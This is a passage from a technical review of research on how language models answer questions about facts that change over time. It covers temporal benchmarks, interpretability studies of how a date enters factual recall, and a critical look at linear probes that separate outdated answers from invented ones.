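Another kind of check changes how the question specifies time. In *EvolveBench*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models about the same facts using either a single date or a full period. For example, they asked who was chief executive of Apple on 1 January 1998, and who held the job from September 1997 to August 2011. Thirteen models did better with the full period, including GPT-4o, which went from 72% to 76%. The two exceptions were small Llama-2 models, and the 7-billion-parameter one fell from 40% to 24%. A full period gives a model more to match against what it has read, but the check is not very useful in practice because whoever writes the question must already know when the term began and ended.

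Zhu and colleagues also asked models about the year 2050, for which the only correct answer is "Unknown". GPT-4o gave that answer 99% of the time and Qwen-2.5-7B 98%, but Llama-3.1-8B gave it only 22% of the time and Llama-3-8B 2%. If a model names an office-holder for 2050, its naming one for 2024 isn't evidence that its training data extend to 2024. Answering "Unknown" is also much easier for 2050 than for a year just after the training cutoff, so even the high scores don't show that a model would decline to name Pennsylvania's governor in 2024.

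### Offering the answer as an option

A model may fail to produce a current answer that it did learn. Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues tested for this in *When Facts Change* (2025) by asking the same question in open and multiple-choice form. They built their benchmark, evolveQA, from date-stamped announcements about the cloud services AWS and Azure and from World Health Organization reports on disease outbreaks. A language model grouped the documents by topic, found details that changed over time and wrote questions about them. One question is how many AWS regions support the search service Kendra, and the answer rose from 4 to 5 to 7.

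For each of the 12 models they tested, Nakshatri and colleagues discarded every document published after that model's cutoff, so the correct answer is the latest one the model could have read. The largest version of the question set has 922 questions. In a sample of 100 questions checked by hand, 80 passed all the quality checks, and about 92% of the reference answers were correct.

On open questions, the models gave the current answer 12% to 51% of the time, depending on the model and subject, and an outdated one 23% to 55% of the time. Some of the outdated answers may still be true, because the benchmark includes questions where new information adds to the old without replacing it. When the current answer was among the options, accuracy rose to between 53% and 76%.

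Nakshatri and colleagues found that models sometimes gave an outdated answer to an open question and then chose the current option. Averaged over the 12 models, the rate was 32% for the outbreak reports, 41% for Azure and 45% for AWS. They conclude that the models have stored the newer information but often fail to recall it unprompted.

The strength of this evidence depends on what the percentages are shares of. They are most naturally read as shares of the outdated answers. With four options, a model that knew nothing would choose correctly 25% of the time, and correcting for lucky guesses at that rate leaves only 10% to 27% of outdated answers for which the model had also stored the current one. This correction probably subtracts too much, since a model that has learned only the old answer will tend to choose it when it appears among the options. The wording also allows the percentages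 to be shares of the correct choices, in which case the models chose correctly after roughly 60% of their outdated answers.

A model may also choose the correct answer without remembering it. Cloud services usually expand, so 7 is a good guess for the number of regions even if the model has never read the figure. The benchmark's third format partly rules this out by pairing a yes-or-no question about the current answer with one about a wrong answer and requiring the model to get both right. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time, and the models scored between 33% and 68%. So they seem to recognise more current facts than they produce, but the gap is probably smaller than the multiple-choice scores suggest.

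Outdated answers still interfere when the current answer is among the options. GPT-4.1-mini answered 48% of AWS questions correctly when the wrong options included outdated answers, compared with 63% of all AWS questions. Adding a current date to the open questions changed accuracy by less than five points in either direction for every model and subject. Specifying the product and feature helped more, raising accuracy by up to 11 points.

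All the changes in evolveQA happened before the models' cutoffs, so its outdated answers are like Toshiba for Dynabook, not Wolf for Pennsylvania in 2024. Multiple choice can uncover a newer answer only if the model has learned it. If Llama-2 answers "Tuchel" for PSG in 2024, offering Pochettino and Galtier as options could show whether it had learned of either successor. Offering Josh Shapiro as an option for governor can't uncover a newer answer, because Llama-2's training text ended before he was elected. If Llama-2 did choose him, it might be because that text mentioned him as a candidate.

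## How recall inside the network produces each failure

Research on how models recall facts mostly covers correct answers, so the easiest way to see how outdated and invented answers could arise is to start with a model correctly answering a question tied to a date.

### From the question to the answer

Each layer of a transformer has two parts. Attention heads copy information only from earlier token positions to later ones, so the vector at each position can't depend on words that come after it. An MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) transforms the vector at each position separately.

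Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, summarise an influential account by Geva and colleagues of how a model completes an undated sentence such as "The capital of France is". In the early layers, the vector at "France" gains attributes of the country. The final position, at "is", then collects information about which attribute is needed, and the upper layers extract "Paris".

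A question about a specific year needs one more step, because a model may have stored different answers for different years. Niwa and colleagues studied this step with prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The correct answer is Real Madrid, but for 2020 it would be Juventus. They used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. For each model, they kept only the subjects for which it gave correct and different answers for at least two years.

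To find where the year matters, they stopped particular tokens from attending to it and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. The year turned out to affect the answer by two routes:

- **Through the subject.** In the early to middle layers, the tokens of "Cristiano Ronaldo" take in the year, and the vector there comes to favour his club in 2010. The final position then reads that vector.
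- **Directly.** From the middle layers onward, the final position takes in the year itself. MLPs in the upper layers turn it into a preference for Real Madrid over Juventus.

The relation, here "played for", mainly determines which attention heads read the subject's vector. Niwa and colleagues identified the heads whose reading of the subject changed most with the relation, then removed what those heads read from the subject. This changed the model's top answer in 52% to 67% of prompts, compared with 8% to 12% for randomly chosen heads that contributed about as much.

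The model uses both routes for most questions. Niwa and colleagues measured how far the correct answer's logit, its raw score before conversion to a probability, exceeded that of the correct answer for another year. Opening one route at a time raised this margin, and the two gains added up to within 7% of the gain with both open. Where at least one route helped, both did in 73% to 82% of cases. The subject route supplied 64% to 75% of the combined gain for questions about the post someone held, but only 20% to 46% for questions about sports teams.

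Word order limits which routes are available. The model can add information about the year to its representation of the "Pennsylvania" tokens in "In 2024, the governor of Pennsylvania is", but not in "Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024?", where the year comes later. Niwa and colleagues tested only prompts that begin with the year, so the balance they found may not hold for questions in the more usual order.

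### Where an outdated or invented name can enter

Suppose Llama-2 has to complete "In 2024, the coach of PSG is". Luis Enrique took the job after its training cutoff, so the model can't have learned that he holds it. It could produce an outdated name in at least two ways. The year may have too little effect on the vector at "PSG", so the model would name the coach most prominent in the training text, perhaps Tuchel. Or the year may have its full effect but match none of the stored coaches, in which case the model would likely name the most recent one, Galtier.

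If that is right, answers that name an earlier holder could have a different cause from those that name the holder at cutoff. One check would be to ask who held the post in 2019, 2022 and 2024. A model that answers "Tuchel" every time is probably making little use of the year. Blocking attention to the year would test this more directly. If the model makes little use of the year, the probability of "Tuchel" should barely change.

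A model can give an invented name when it has stored no holder for the position. It still has to produce a next token, and "coach" together with "NK Lokomotiva" may be enough to favour well-known Croatian coaches such as Bilić. A model may also have stored the right holder so weakly that someone else with a strong link to the subject gets a higher score. If a model named Pat Toomey as governor of Pennsylvania, it may have processed the relation incorrectly, because it would have retrieved a politician who represented the state but in a different office.

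All of these explanations are inferences from how correct recall works. Niwa and colleagues excluded wrong answers, and Elbadry and colleagues started their patching experiments from prompts that the model answers correctly.

### Attention heads that respond to dates

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, looked for the components that connect a year with a fact. For each fact, they estimated how much the log-probability of the correct answer would fall without each connection in the network. They kept the connections with the largest effect, and call the resulting sub-network a circuit. They built circuits for facts that change, such as presidents and athletes' teams, as of 1999, 2004 and 2009. They also built circuits for facts that don't change, such as the colour of a fruit's flesh.

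Two of Llama-2's 1,024 attention heads, in layers 15 and 18, appeared in almost all the dated circuits and in none of the undated ones. Park and colleagues call them temporal heads. They also appeared, though more weakly, when the prompt replaced "In 2004" with "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens", so they don't respond only to digits. Qwen1.5-7B and Phi-3-mini, a smaller Microsoft model, each had one such head.

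Park and colleagues then set the output of these heads to zero. The table shows results before and after this change. The first two columns give the average probability of the correct answer, and the last gives the score on TriviaQA, a general trivia test.

| Model | Dated facts | Unchanging facts | TriviaQA (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 29.7% → 25.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 22.4% → 19.8% | 62.7% → 62.6% | 49.7 → 49.5 |
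| Phi-3-mini | 35.4% → 26.0% | 59.8% → 60.6% | 46.8 → 46.2 |

Without the heads, the probability of the correct answer falls more for dated facts than for the others in every model, but the size of the fall varies widely by category. Phi-3's fall comes almost entirely from one of the seven categories, national defence budgets, where the probability dropped from 73.7% to 11.5%. Excluding that category, its average goes from 29.1% to 28.4%. Nearly half of Llama-2's fall comes from questions about the highest-grossing film of a year. For presidents, the category closest to the governorship of Pennsylvania, Llama-2 went from 80.7% to 75.6%. The heads clearly contribute to dated recall in Llama-2, but most of its recall of presidents remained without them.

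Removing the heads also moved probability towards presidents from other years, particularly around the years when South Korea changed presidents. This looks like a way to produce stale recall, but Park and colleagues divided the probability only among the recorded candidates, so any probability the correct president lost had to go to another real president. The measure therefore could not show whether the model had also become more likely to invent a name.

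They also tried the reverse, taking the layer-18 head's output from prompts the model handled well and adding it to a prompt it got wrong. The answer changed from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, the correct president for that year. This is only one example, but it fits the idea that a model can store the right holder and still name the wrong one because the year has too little effect on its answer.

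### Following the year with activation patching

Removing an attention head shows whether it affects the answer. To find where a piece of information is at a given layer, researchers use activation patching. They run a model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copy the vector at one position and layer from the first run into the second, and check whether the answer changes to match the first prompt.

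For example, suppose a model correctly names Tom Corbett as governor of Pennsylvania for 2013 (the clean prompt) and Tom Wolf for 2018 (the corrupted prompt). Let ld be the logit of Corbett minus the logit of Wolf. Elbadry and colleagues define

recovery = (ld_patched − ld_corrupted) / (ld_clean − ld_corrupted).

If ld is 3 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, the gap is 5. If copying the vector at "Pennsylvania" from the clean run into the corrupted run raises ld to 2, recovery is (2 + 2) / 5 = 0.8, so the vector at that position carries most of what distinguishes 2013 from 2018. A recovery of 0 would mean that the patch did not change ld.

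Elbadry and colleagues first patched the position of the year. In Llama-2, recovery there stays at about 1 through layer 15 and is below 0.05 from layer 19 onward. By then, other positions hold the information from the year. The table gives the highest recovery at the last token of the entity's name, such as "Pennsylvania", and at the final position, where the model writes its answer.

| Model | Prompt pairs | Entity position | Final position |
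|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 75 | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| Mistral-7B | 93 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 77 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 133 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 33 | 0.01 | 0.86 |

They conclude that Llama-2 and Mistral carry the year at the entity position, while the other four models carry it at the final position. They attribute the difference to chat formatting, since the other four insert a header of four to six tokens before the answer.

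For Llama-2 and Mistral, the appendix describes three stages at the entity position. In layers 6 to 15, attention heads bring in the year. In layers 16 to 19, MLPs select among the stored holders, and recovery in Llama-2 rises from 0.13 to 1.29. Recovery then levels off, and heads in layers 29 to 31 pass the result to the final position. The 1.29 seems inconsistent with the table, where Llama-2's highest recovery at the entity position is 1.06.

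The high values at the final position are weak evidence about the route, because the network computes the next token from the vector at that position. Replacing that vector late enough restores most of the answer in any model, and at this position all six models peak in their last layer. The division into two groups is therefore based on the entity column.

The near-zero values in that column conflict with the results of Niwa and colleagues, who patched the last token of the subject in models that included the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Across their four models, patching at the best layer raised the logit of the correct answer by 59% to 77% of the gap between the two prompts for questions about posts, and by 29% to 50% for sports teams. The logits of answers for other years hardly changed. An average "year" vector taken from other subjects recovered at most a quarter of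 the effect, so the patched vector seems to hold something specific, such as Ronaldo's situation in 2010, and not just the date. Park and colleagues used a related method and also found that Llama-2 merges the year into the subject.

Chat training and formatting may well explain the conflict, or the patch may have landed on the wrong token. Elbadry and colleagues located the entity by matching characters, and an error in that step could produce near-zero recovery in every layer. The four models with near-zero values also have much larger vocabularies than Llama-2 and Mistral, so they split text differently. Replacing "Pennsylvania" with "Ohio" and patching the same position would show whether the position is right, because recovery in the early layers should be high if it is. Until someone runs that check, the claim that models use either one position or the other is weak.

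### Adding up each layer's contribution

Direct logit attribution measures how much each layer adds to an answer's score, or logit. A token's logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last residual-stream vector, and that vector is the sum of the layers' outputs. If the final rescaling is held fixed, the logit can therefore be split into one contribution per layer. For example, if four layers add 0.1, 0.4, 2.5 and 1.0 to the logit of "Wolf", the total is 4.0 and the third layer contributes the most.

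Elbadry and colleagues applied this to the MLPs, using the answer the model actually gave. They plotted the contribution of each layer for stale answers and for confabulations, then correlated the two curves.

| Model | Correlation between the curves | Layer where both peak |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.986 | 29 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.947 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.883 | 29 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.815 | 23 |
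| Gemma-2-9B | 0.993 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.997 | 0 |

(The Gemma peaks at layer 0 are a known artefact of models that use the same vectors for reading and writing tokens. Leaving out that layer keeps both correlations above 0.96.)

The first version of the study concludes that the retrieval circuit "commits identically to stale and fabricated answers", and that this is why output confidence can't separate them. The correlations don't support a conclusion this strong, because a correlation compares only the shapes of two curves, not their heights. If the four layers in the example added 0.05, 0.2, 1.25 and 0.5 to the logit of an invented name, that curve would correlate perfectly with Wolf's, although the model would have committed half as strongly. Stale answers have lower entropy on average, which suggests that the strength of commitment does differ.

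A more basic problem is that any two kinds of answer might produce similar curves. Some layers have to raise the logit of the chosen token whatever the answer is, and they may be much the same layers each time. Niwa and colleagues found that the MLPs write the preference for the correct year's answer in the upper layers too. A comparison with correct answers is missing. If stale and correct answers also correlate at about 0.94, the average for the six models above, the method can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and its failure to distinguish stale from invented answers would mean little. A much lower correlation between stale and correct answers would be evidence that stale and invented answers share something.

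Averaging can also hide differences between individual answers, since some confabulations may come from a strong but mistaken association and others from no particular one. The averages are also noisy for some models. Qwen-2.5 has the lowest correlation, but it also gave the fewest stale answers, so its curve would probably change with a different set of questions. Comparing two random halves of the stale answers would show how high a correlation to expect between answers of the same kind.

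Finally, these curves leave out the attention heads, which carry the year and read the subject. Two answers could draw on very different information and still pass through the same final MLPs. Niwa and colleagues used a better version of the method, which measures how much more each MLP contributes to the correct answer's logit than to the logit of another year's answer. They compared this difference between two runs that differed only in the year, which cancels whatever the runs have in common. A similar test on stale answers could track how much each layer raises Tuchel's logit relative to Galtier's as the year changes.

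### Errors tied to the subject and errors detached from it

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* sorts wrong answers by how much they depend on the subject of the question. The study tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. For each wrong answer, it blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how far the next-token probabilities shifted. It classed the error as an associated hallucination if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

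Llama-3 gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. The study tested how well several detectors could tell each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3, with Mistral's in brackets.

| Detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the final token's activations | 0.69 (0.63) | 0.93 (0.92) |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 (0.46) | 0.86 (0.89) |
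| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 (0.62) | 0.84 (0.84) |

According to the study, activations mostly reflect whether a model is drawing on what it has learned about the subject, rather than whether the answer is true. When it does, the final position receives a lot of information specific to that subject, and the activations for different questions become less similar. By layer 25 of Llama-3, their average cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) is about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors, and about 0.5 for unassociated errors.

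Associated errors are also more common for well-known people. They make up 14% of answers about the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views and 1% of answers about those with the fewest. Unassociated errors rise from 34% of answers about the most-viewed subjects to 94% of answers about the least-viewed.

Associated errors resemble correct answers partly by definition, because the study selected those errors for depending strongly on the subject. The study acknowledges this for its attention measurements. Corrupting the vectors at the subject and at the final token also affected both in much the same way, and this evidence depends less on the definition.

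The threshold for counting an error as "associated" is the average for correct answers, so many correct answers must fall below it. An "unassociated" error can therefore depend on the subject as much as many correct answers do. A lower threshold would move some of these errors into the associated group and might make that group easier to detect.

The study did not test outdated facts. Its questions have no dates, and they ask about facts that don't change, such as a person's parents and date of birth, as well as spouses, who can change. If a model named a former husband, the study would count that outdated answer as a hallucination, so a few of the associated errors may be outdated answers.

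Stale recall probably resembles the associated kind in most respects. A model is unlikely to name Tuchel for PSG unless it has learned something that connects them, so blocking attention to "PSG" should change the answer a great deal. The resemblance is probably incomplete, though. The answer's probability did not help distinguish associated errors from correct answers, whereas stale answers in the Elbadry study had noticeably lower confidence than correct ones. Competition among possible answers could explain this difference. A person has only one father, but PSG has had several coaches, and a model that has learned about Tuchel, Pochettino and Galtier may divide its probability among them.

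Confabulations, as Elbadry and colleagues use the term, probably fall into both groups. Naming Toomey as governor of Pennsylvania would be an associated error, and giving a random Croatian name for the chair of a small company would be an unassociated one. So even if nearly every stale answer depended on its subject, a detector of that dependence would also flag some invented answers. Whether the model has also learned the correct answer is a separate question.

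Other work has found internal signals of truth that depend less on the question. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that some cues to an answer's truth come from information that flows from the question to the answer, and others from the answer by itself. It links the two pathways to the limits of what a model knows. Outdated answers could be hard to detect through either pathway. For example, the question about Pennsylvania leads strongly to Wolf, and much of the training text describes Wolf as governor.

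The attention-blocking test would be easy to run on the outdated answers and confabulations that Elbadry and colleagues already have. Blocking attention to the entity and to the year in separate runs would show how many answers of each kind depend on each. An outdated answer that depends on the entity but not on the year would be good evidence that the model had retrieved a real holder of the post regardless of when he held it.

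## Training a probe for drift and finding out what it reads

Elbadry and colleagues could train a linear probe from activations and labels without first explaining how Llama-2 recalls names or why it answers "Tuchel". Their drift probe predicts whether the correct holder took office after the model's cutoff, whatever name the model gave.

### How the probe works

For each question, they let the model write its answer and recorded the residual stream in every layer at the answer's first token. Llama-2 opens with a blank token, so they used its second. By that position the network has processed the whole question, including the year, and apparently the first piece of the name.

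If h is the recorded vector, the probe computes

ŷ = σ(w · h + b),

where w holds the weights, b is the constant and σ is the logistic function. Training looks for the weights that minimise

−[y ln ŷ + (1 − y) ln(1 − ŷ)] + λ Σ|wᵢ|,

with the first part averaged over the training questions. Here y is 1 for a drifted question and 0 for any other. The first part penalises confident mistakes: a drifted question that gets a probability of 0.88 adds 0.13, and one that gets 0.27 adds 1.31. The second part penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero. Without it, a probe with 4,096 weights could simply memorise the labels of a thousand questions. Elbadry and colleagues chose λ from five values by cross-validation within the training data, and repeated examples of the rarer class until the two classes were equal in size.

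The training set contained 80% of the facts and the test set the other 20%, with all questions about the same job in the same set. Otherwise the probe could learn from "Who coaches PSG in 2024?" that PSG has a new coach, and then get the 2026 question right from the club's name.

Finally, Elbadry and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer and reported the best one. Picking the best of 27 to 43 layers makes the score higher than it would be on new data. They argue that the effect is small, because the five best layers of each model score within 0.007 of one another. But nearby layers carry much the same information, and their probes were tested on the same questions, so questions that were favorable by chance would raise all five scores. Choosing the layer using a separate set of questions would have avoided the problem.

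### The calendar shortcut

All the drifted questions concern recent years, so a probe can score well just by detecting the year in the question. To limit this shortcut, Elbadry and colleagues trained and tested the probe again on a "controlled split", which contains only questions about years after the model's cutoff. If that means calendar years after the cutoff year, the split covers 2023 to 2026 for Llama-2 and only 2025 and 2026 for the three models with a cutoff of June 2024.

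| Model | All years: best layer | All years: AUROC | Controlled: best layer | Controlled: AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 30 | 0.975 | 24 | 0.951 | 0.927–0.971 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 | 0.973 | 6 | 0.929 | 0.895–0.955 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 | 0.959 | 29 | 0.932 | 0.901–0.962 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8 | 0.961 | 10 | 0.854 | 0.783–0.918 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10 | 0.961 | 33 | 0.825 | 0.739–0.888 |
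| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 0.942 | 13 | 0.844 | 0.780–0.905 |

The control lowers the probe's score by 0.02 to 0.04 for the three models with earlier cutoffs and by 0.10 to 0.14 for the other three. The models with later cutoffs also have wider intervals, because fewer posts changed hands after those cutoffs. Based on the label counts, a 20% test set holds about 240 drifted questions for Llama-2 and about 50 for each model with a June 2024 cutoff. The intervals come from resampling the test questions, so they leave out variation from training on a different set of facts.

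A small neural network trained on the same drift labels did much worse on some models. It scored 0.63 on Qwen-2.5 and 0.75 on Gemma-2-9B, and averaged 0.82 across all models. Elbadry and colleagues take that average to confirm that the signal is easy to read. They selected the network's layer differently, which may explain much of the difference, but the Qwen-2.5 result suggests that a high score on that model depends a good deal on the layer and the training method.

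The year still carries information within the controlled split, so it may have contributed more than the average drop of 0.07, which they treat as an upper bound. Suppose holders leave at a steady rate and stay four years on average. After a cutoff of September 2022, about 17% of posts would have a new holder by 2023, 35% by 2024, 50% by 2025 and 61% by 2026. With equal numbers of questions about each year, ranking them by year alone would give an AUROC of 0.69. With only 2025 and 2026 left, as for the later models, it would give 0.60. These figures come from made-up tenures, but the real dataset must contain some effect of this kind.

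### Telling stale recall from confabulation

Elbadry and colleagues trained a second probe to separate outdated answers from invented ones, using only answers labelled STALE-RECALL or CONFABULATION. This probe has the highest scores in the study. The last column of the table shows 20% of each model's stale answers, before the restriction on years.

| Model | AUROC | 95% interval | Stale answers in the dataset | Expected in the test set |
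|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.965 | 0.936–0.989 | 190 | 38 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.990 | 0.969–0.999 | 58 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.987 | 0.965–0.998 | 76 | 15 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.889 | 0.756–0.978 | 18 | 4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.939 | 0.849–0.989 | 71 | 14 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.995 | 0.981–0.999 | 41 | 8 |

Qwen's test set has only four stale answers, so each accounts for a quarter of the score. Qwen would score 0.889 if three of them ranked above every confabulation and the fourth ranked above 56% of them. Gemma-2-2B's 0.995 is based on about eight stale answers. The study again reports the best layer's score, and with so few cases, some layer was likely to do very well by chance. The Llama-2 result is strong and the most reliable.

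It is less clear what the probe detects. A model that names a real former coach must have learned something about the club, whereas most confabulations probably concern clubs and companies it learned very little about. A probe that detected only how familiar the model was with the subject would therefore do well at this task without any information about time.

A linear probe does seem able to detect familiarity. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of questions and answers about famous people, one set after another. They replaced each name with a random alias so that the model could not use what it already knew. When they averaged the activations for each set, the six averages lined up in the order of training. Probes distinguished the earliest set from the latest with more than 90% accuracy, even for aliases they had not seen.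 Sets that the model had not yet been trained on lay at one end of the line and the most recent set at the other. Training on one set for 15 passes instead of 5 moved that set's average further towards the recent end.

So one direction reflected both how recently and how much a model had read about someone. A similar direction could separate Llama-2's answers about PSG from its answers about NK Lokomotiva. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran checks suggesting that the model's confidence does not fully explain the effect, but they do not rule out that the direction reflects some notion of confidence.

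Applying the stale-versus-confabulated probe to correct answers can help show what it relies on. If the probe scores them like stale ones, it probably detects that the model has retrieved something it learned about the subject, which would still be useful to know about a wrong answer. A second check is to compare stale and invented answers about equally well-known clubs. The probe also needs testing on answers like "Wolf", because its training data left out everyone who was still in office at the cutoff.

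### Anachronisms

Elbadry and colleagues compared the drift probe's scores for stale answers and anachronisms to check whether the probe merely responds to the name of a past holder. For example, naming Toshiba as the owner of Dynabook in 2024 would be an anachronism for Llama-2 on the controlled split. The table gives the probe's average score before conversion to a probability, so a positive number means the probe rates drift as more likely than not.

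| Model | Stable-correct | Anachronism | Stale recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | −6.28 | −5.66 | +4.09 |
| Mistral-7B | −3.88 | −2.35 | +2.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.36 | −2.61 | +2.22 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −4.77 | −3.21 | +0.99 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −3.22 | −2.14 | +2.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −3.09 | −2.79 | +2.18 |

Anachronisms score close to correct answers in every model, so the probe isn't just detecting past holders. The comparison can't show much more, because the probe's training labels count anachronisms as undrifted and stale answers as drifted. Any probe that predicts those labels well will score the two differently, whatever it relies on. In the controlled split, anachronisms also come from posts whose holder has stayed since before the cutoff, and stale answers from posts whose holder has changed since. If the first group contains more owners and the second more football coaches, a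 probe could separate them by the kind of post.

### What a model can know about a later change

A probe on Llama-2's activations separates positions that changed hands after the model's training cutoff from positions that did not, with an AUROC of 0.95. The training text ended before these changes, which include PSG's appointment of Luis Enrique. If the cutoff is right, the probe must rely on something in the question, or something already present in 2022, that correlates with later change.

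The simplest explanation is that the model's cutoff is wrong and its training data covered some of the changes. Developers add newer text in later phases of training, and van Adrichem and colleagues saw the effect in OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The year at which it switches from the past tense to the present or future moved from 2022 to 2024 between the first and second stages of pretraining.

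A model trained on text about a change can still give the old answer. Hossain and colleagues studied outdated answers where they could show that the model had also stored the newer fact. In four models, putting a date before the question produced the newer answer in 61% to 81% of those cases. A probe could conceivably detect the newer name even when the model gives the older one.

Leaked data can explain only the detection of changes that came soon after the stated cutoff. Google released Gemma-2-9B in June 2024, the month of its stated cutoff, so its training data can't include the changes in the controlled split, yet its probe still scores 0.825. For Llama-3.1, the independent estimates in the section on labelling put the real cutoff earlier than the stated one, which makes its probe's score of 0.932 harder to explain by leakage. Breaking the scores down by the date of the change would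 show how much leaked data contributes. A probe that depended on it would detect changes from the first months after the cutoff but miss those from two years later.

A more promising explanation is that the probe detects how often the answer to each type of question typically changes. Football clubs replace coaches every couple of years, while a company can keep the same owner for decades. A probe that could distinguish questions about coaches from questions about owners would predict drift fairly well without any information about what happened later.

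There is good evidence that activations differ between facts that can change and facts that can't. For *MULAN*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) collected 35 relations from Wikidata, of which 13 can change, such as a player's team, and the rest are fixed, such as a place of birth. They trained linear probes on the last layer of six models with about 7 billion parameters, including Llama-2's chat version, and tested them on relations left out of the probes' training. The probes classified 74% to 89% of the facts correctly, depending on the model and the type of fixed relation.

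Fierro and colleagues also tested simpler explanations for the probes' accuracy. A classifier that saw only the wording of the question templates got 60% to 64% right. They also checked whether the probes might be relying on fame, since changeable facts could involve less famous subjects. Among subjects of similar fame, where guessing by fame would have been right 46% of the time, the probes for fixed facts with a single answer were right 85% to 95% of the time. When the researchers assigned "changeable" and "fixed" to the relations at random, encoding the labels with the help of a probe took 2 to 14 times as many bits, so the real distinction is much easier to learn than an arbitrary one.

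All four relations in the Elbadry dataset can change, so *MULAN* doesn't directly explain the drift scores. The drift probe would have to use a finer distinction, such as how quickly each kind of post gets a new holder, or which clubs sack their coaches most often. A model that separates birthplaces from teams probably also separates coaches from owners, but none of these studies tested that.

A probe may not need a language model's knowledge to tell whether an answer is likely to change, because this can be predicted largely from the question. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) had linguists label real users' questions by whether the answer changes over time, then trained a small text classifier on 3,487 labelled questions. On the test questions, it reached an average F1 score of 0.91 across seven languages, better than any of the 12 language models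 they asked directly. The models' uncertainty correlated only weakly with whether an answer changes, at between 0.17 and 0.35.

To estimate how high an AUROC turnover and the year could produce together, suppose that half the questions concern coaches who stay two years on average and half concern owners who stay fifteen. Ranking the questions by the chance of a new holder in the year asked about would give an AUROC of 0.84 over the four years left for Llama-2, and 0.79 over the two years left for the models with a June 2024 cutoff. The 0.79 is within the 95% interval of all three later models. Llama-2's 0.95 is well above 0.84, but differences among clubs and among companies could account for some of the gap. The real mix of posts may give higher or lower figures, which could be calculated from the existing dataset.

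Scheduled changes are the most interesting possibility, because the model could have stored the date when a particular answer will expire. Tom Wolf's final term as governor, for example, had a known end date. Pletenev and colleagues give similar examples from older question sets, such as the host of the next Winter Olympics. If Llama-2 had stored Wolf's departure date, its activations for a question about 2024 could reflect that he would be gone, even though it still answered "Wolf".

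Only some posts have a timetable like this. Most coaches leave when results are bad, and companies change owners with little notice. A probe that relied on schedules should therefore do best on heads of government and worst on owners. It should also score governors in their final permitted term higher than governors who could stand again. Elbadry and colleagues report only one score per model, combining all four relations.

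The last candidate is the distance between the year in the question and the cutoff. The calculations above show that later years bring more drift even within the controlled split. A probe can use this distance only if the model has some internal trace of how late the year is, and van Adrichem and colleagues found one in OLMo2-7B. They found a single direction in the residual stream, at the last token of the year in layers 4 to 22, that determines which verb tense follows an opening such as "In 2030 there". When they copied the activation along this direction from a prompt with another year, the model switched to the tense that fit that year.

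That direction separates past years from future years, rather than events that have happened from events that have not. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried to recover a model's current year from its knowledge of events, its knowledge of current facts, and its use of verb tense, and only verb tense gave a clean result. This suggests that a signal for "later than now" is easier to find in how a model handles dates than in its knowledge of what has happened.

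The best layers also provide evidence about these candidates. According to Elbadry and colleagues, Llama-2 and Mistral select among stored holders in layers 16 to 19, and the drift probe reads the result. This fits Llama-2, whose best controlled layer is 24, but Mistral's best layer is 6, well before the selection. At layer 6 the probe has access to the question and possibly the start of the answer, but not to later layers' work at the same position, and it still scores 0.93. For Mistral at least, much of what predicts drift seems to come from the question.

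### The same question put to two models

Elbadry and colleagues anticipated the objection that their probe detects properties of the question, so they ran a test across two models with different cutoffs. They found positions whose holder changed between the two cutoffs, gave both models identical prompts, and scored each model's activations with that model's own drift probe. For example, PSG appointed Luis Enrique as coach in July 2023, after Llama-2's cutoff and before Qwen-2.5's, so a question about the club's coach in 2024 has drifted for Llama-2 but not for Qwen-2.5.

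Across twelve pairs of models, the probability that the probe for the model with the earlier cutoff gives a higher score than the other model's probe ranges from 0.975 to 0.998. Only the probe for the model with the later cutoff indicated drift in at most 0.2% of cases. Elbadry and colleagues conclude that no property of the input can explain the difference in scores, because only the model's internal state varies.

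But the probes also differ. Each was trained on labels based on its own model's cutoff, so the two can respond differently to the same feature of a question. Suppose each probe detects only the year and subtracts a threshold learned from those labels, 2022.5 for Llama-2 and 2024.5 for Qwen-2.5.

| Year in the question | Score from Llama-2's probe | Score from Qwen-2.5's probe |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
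| 2024 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2025 | +2.5 | +0.5 |
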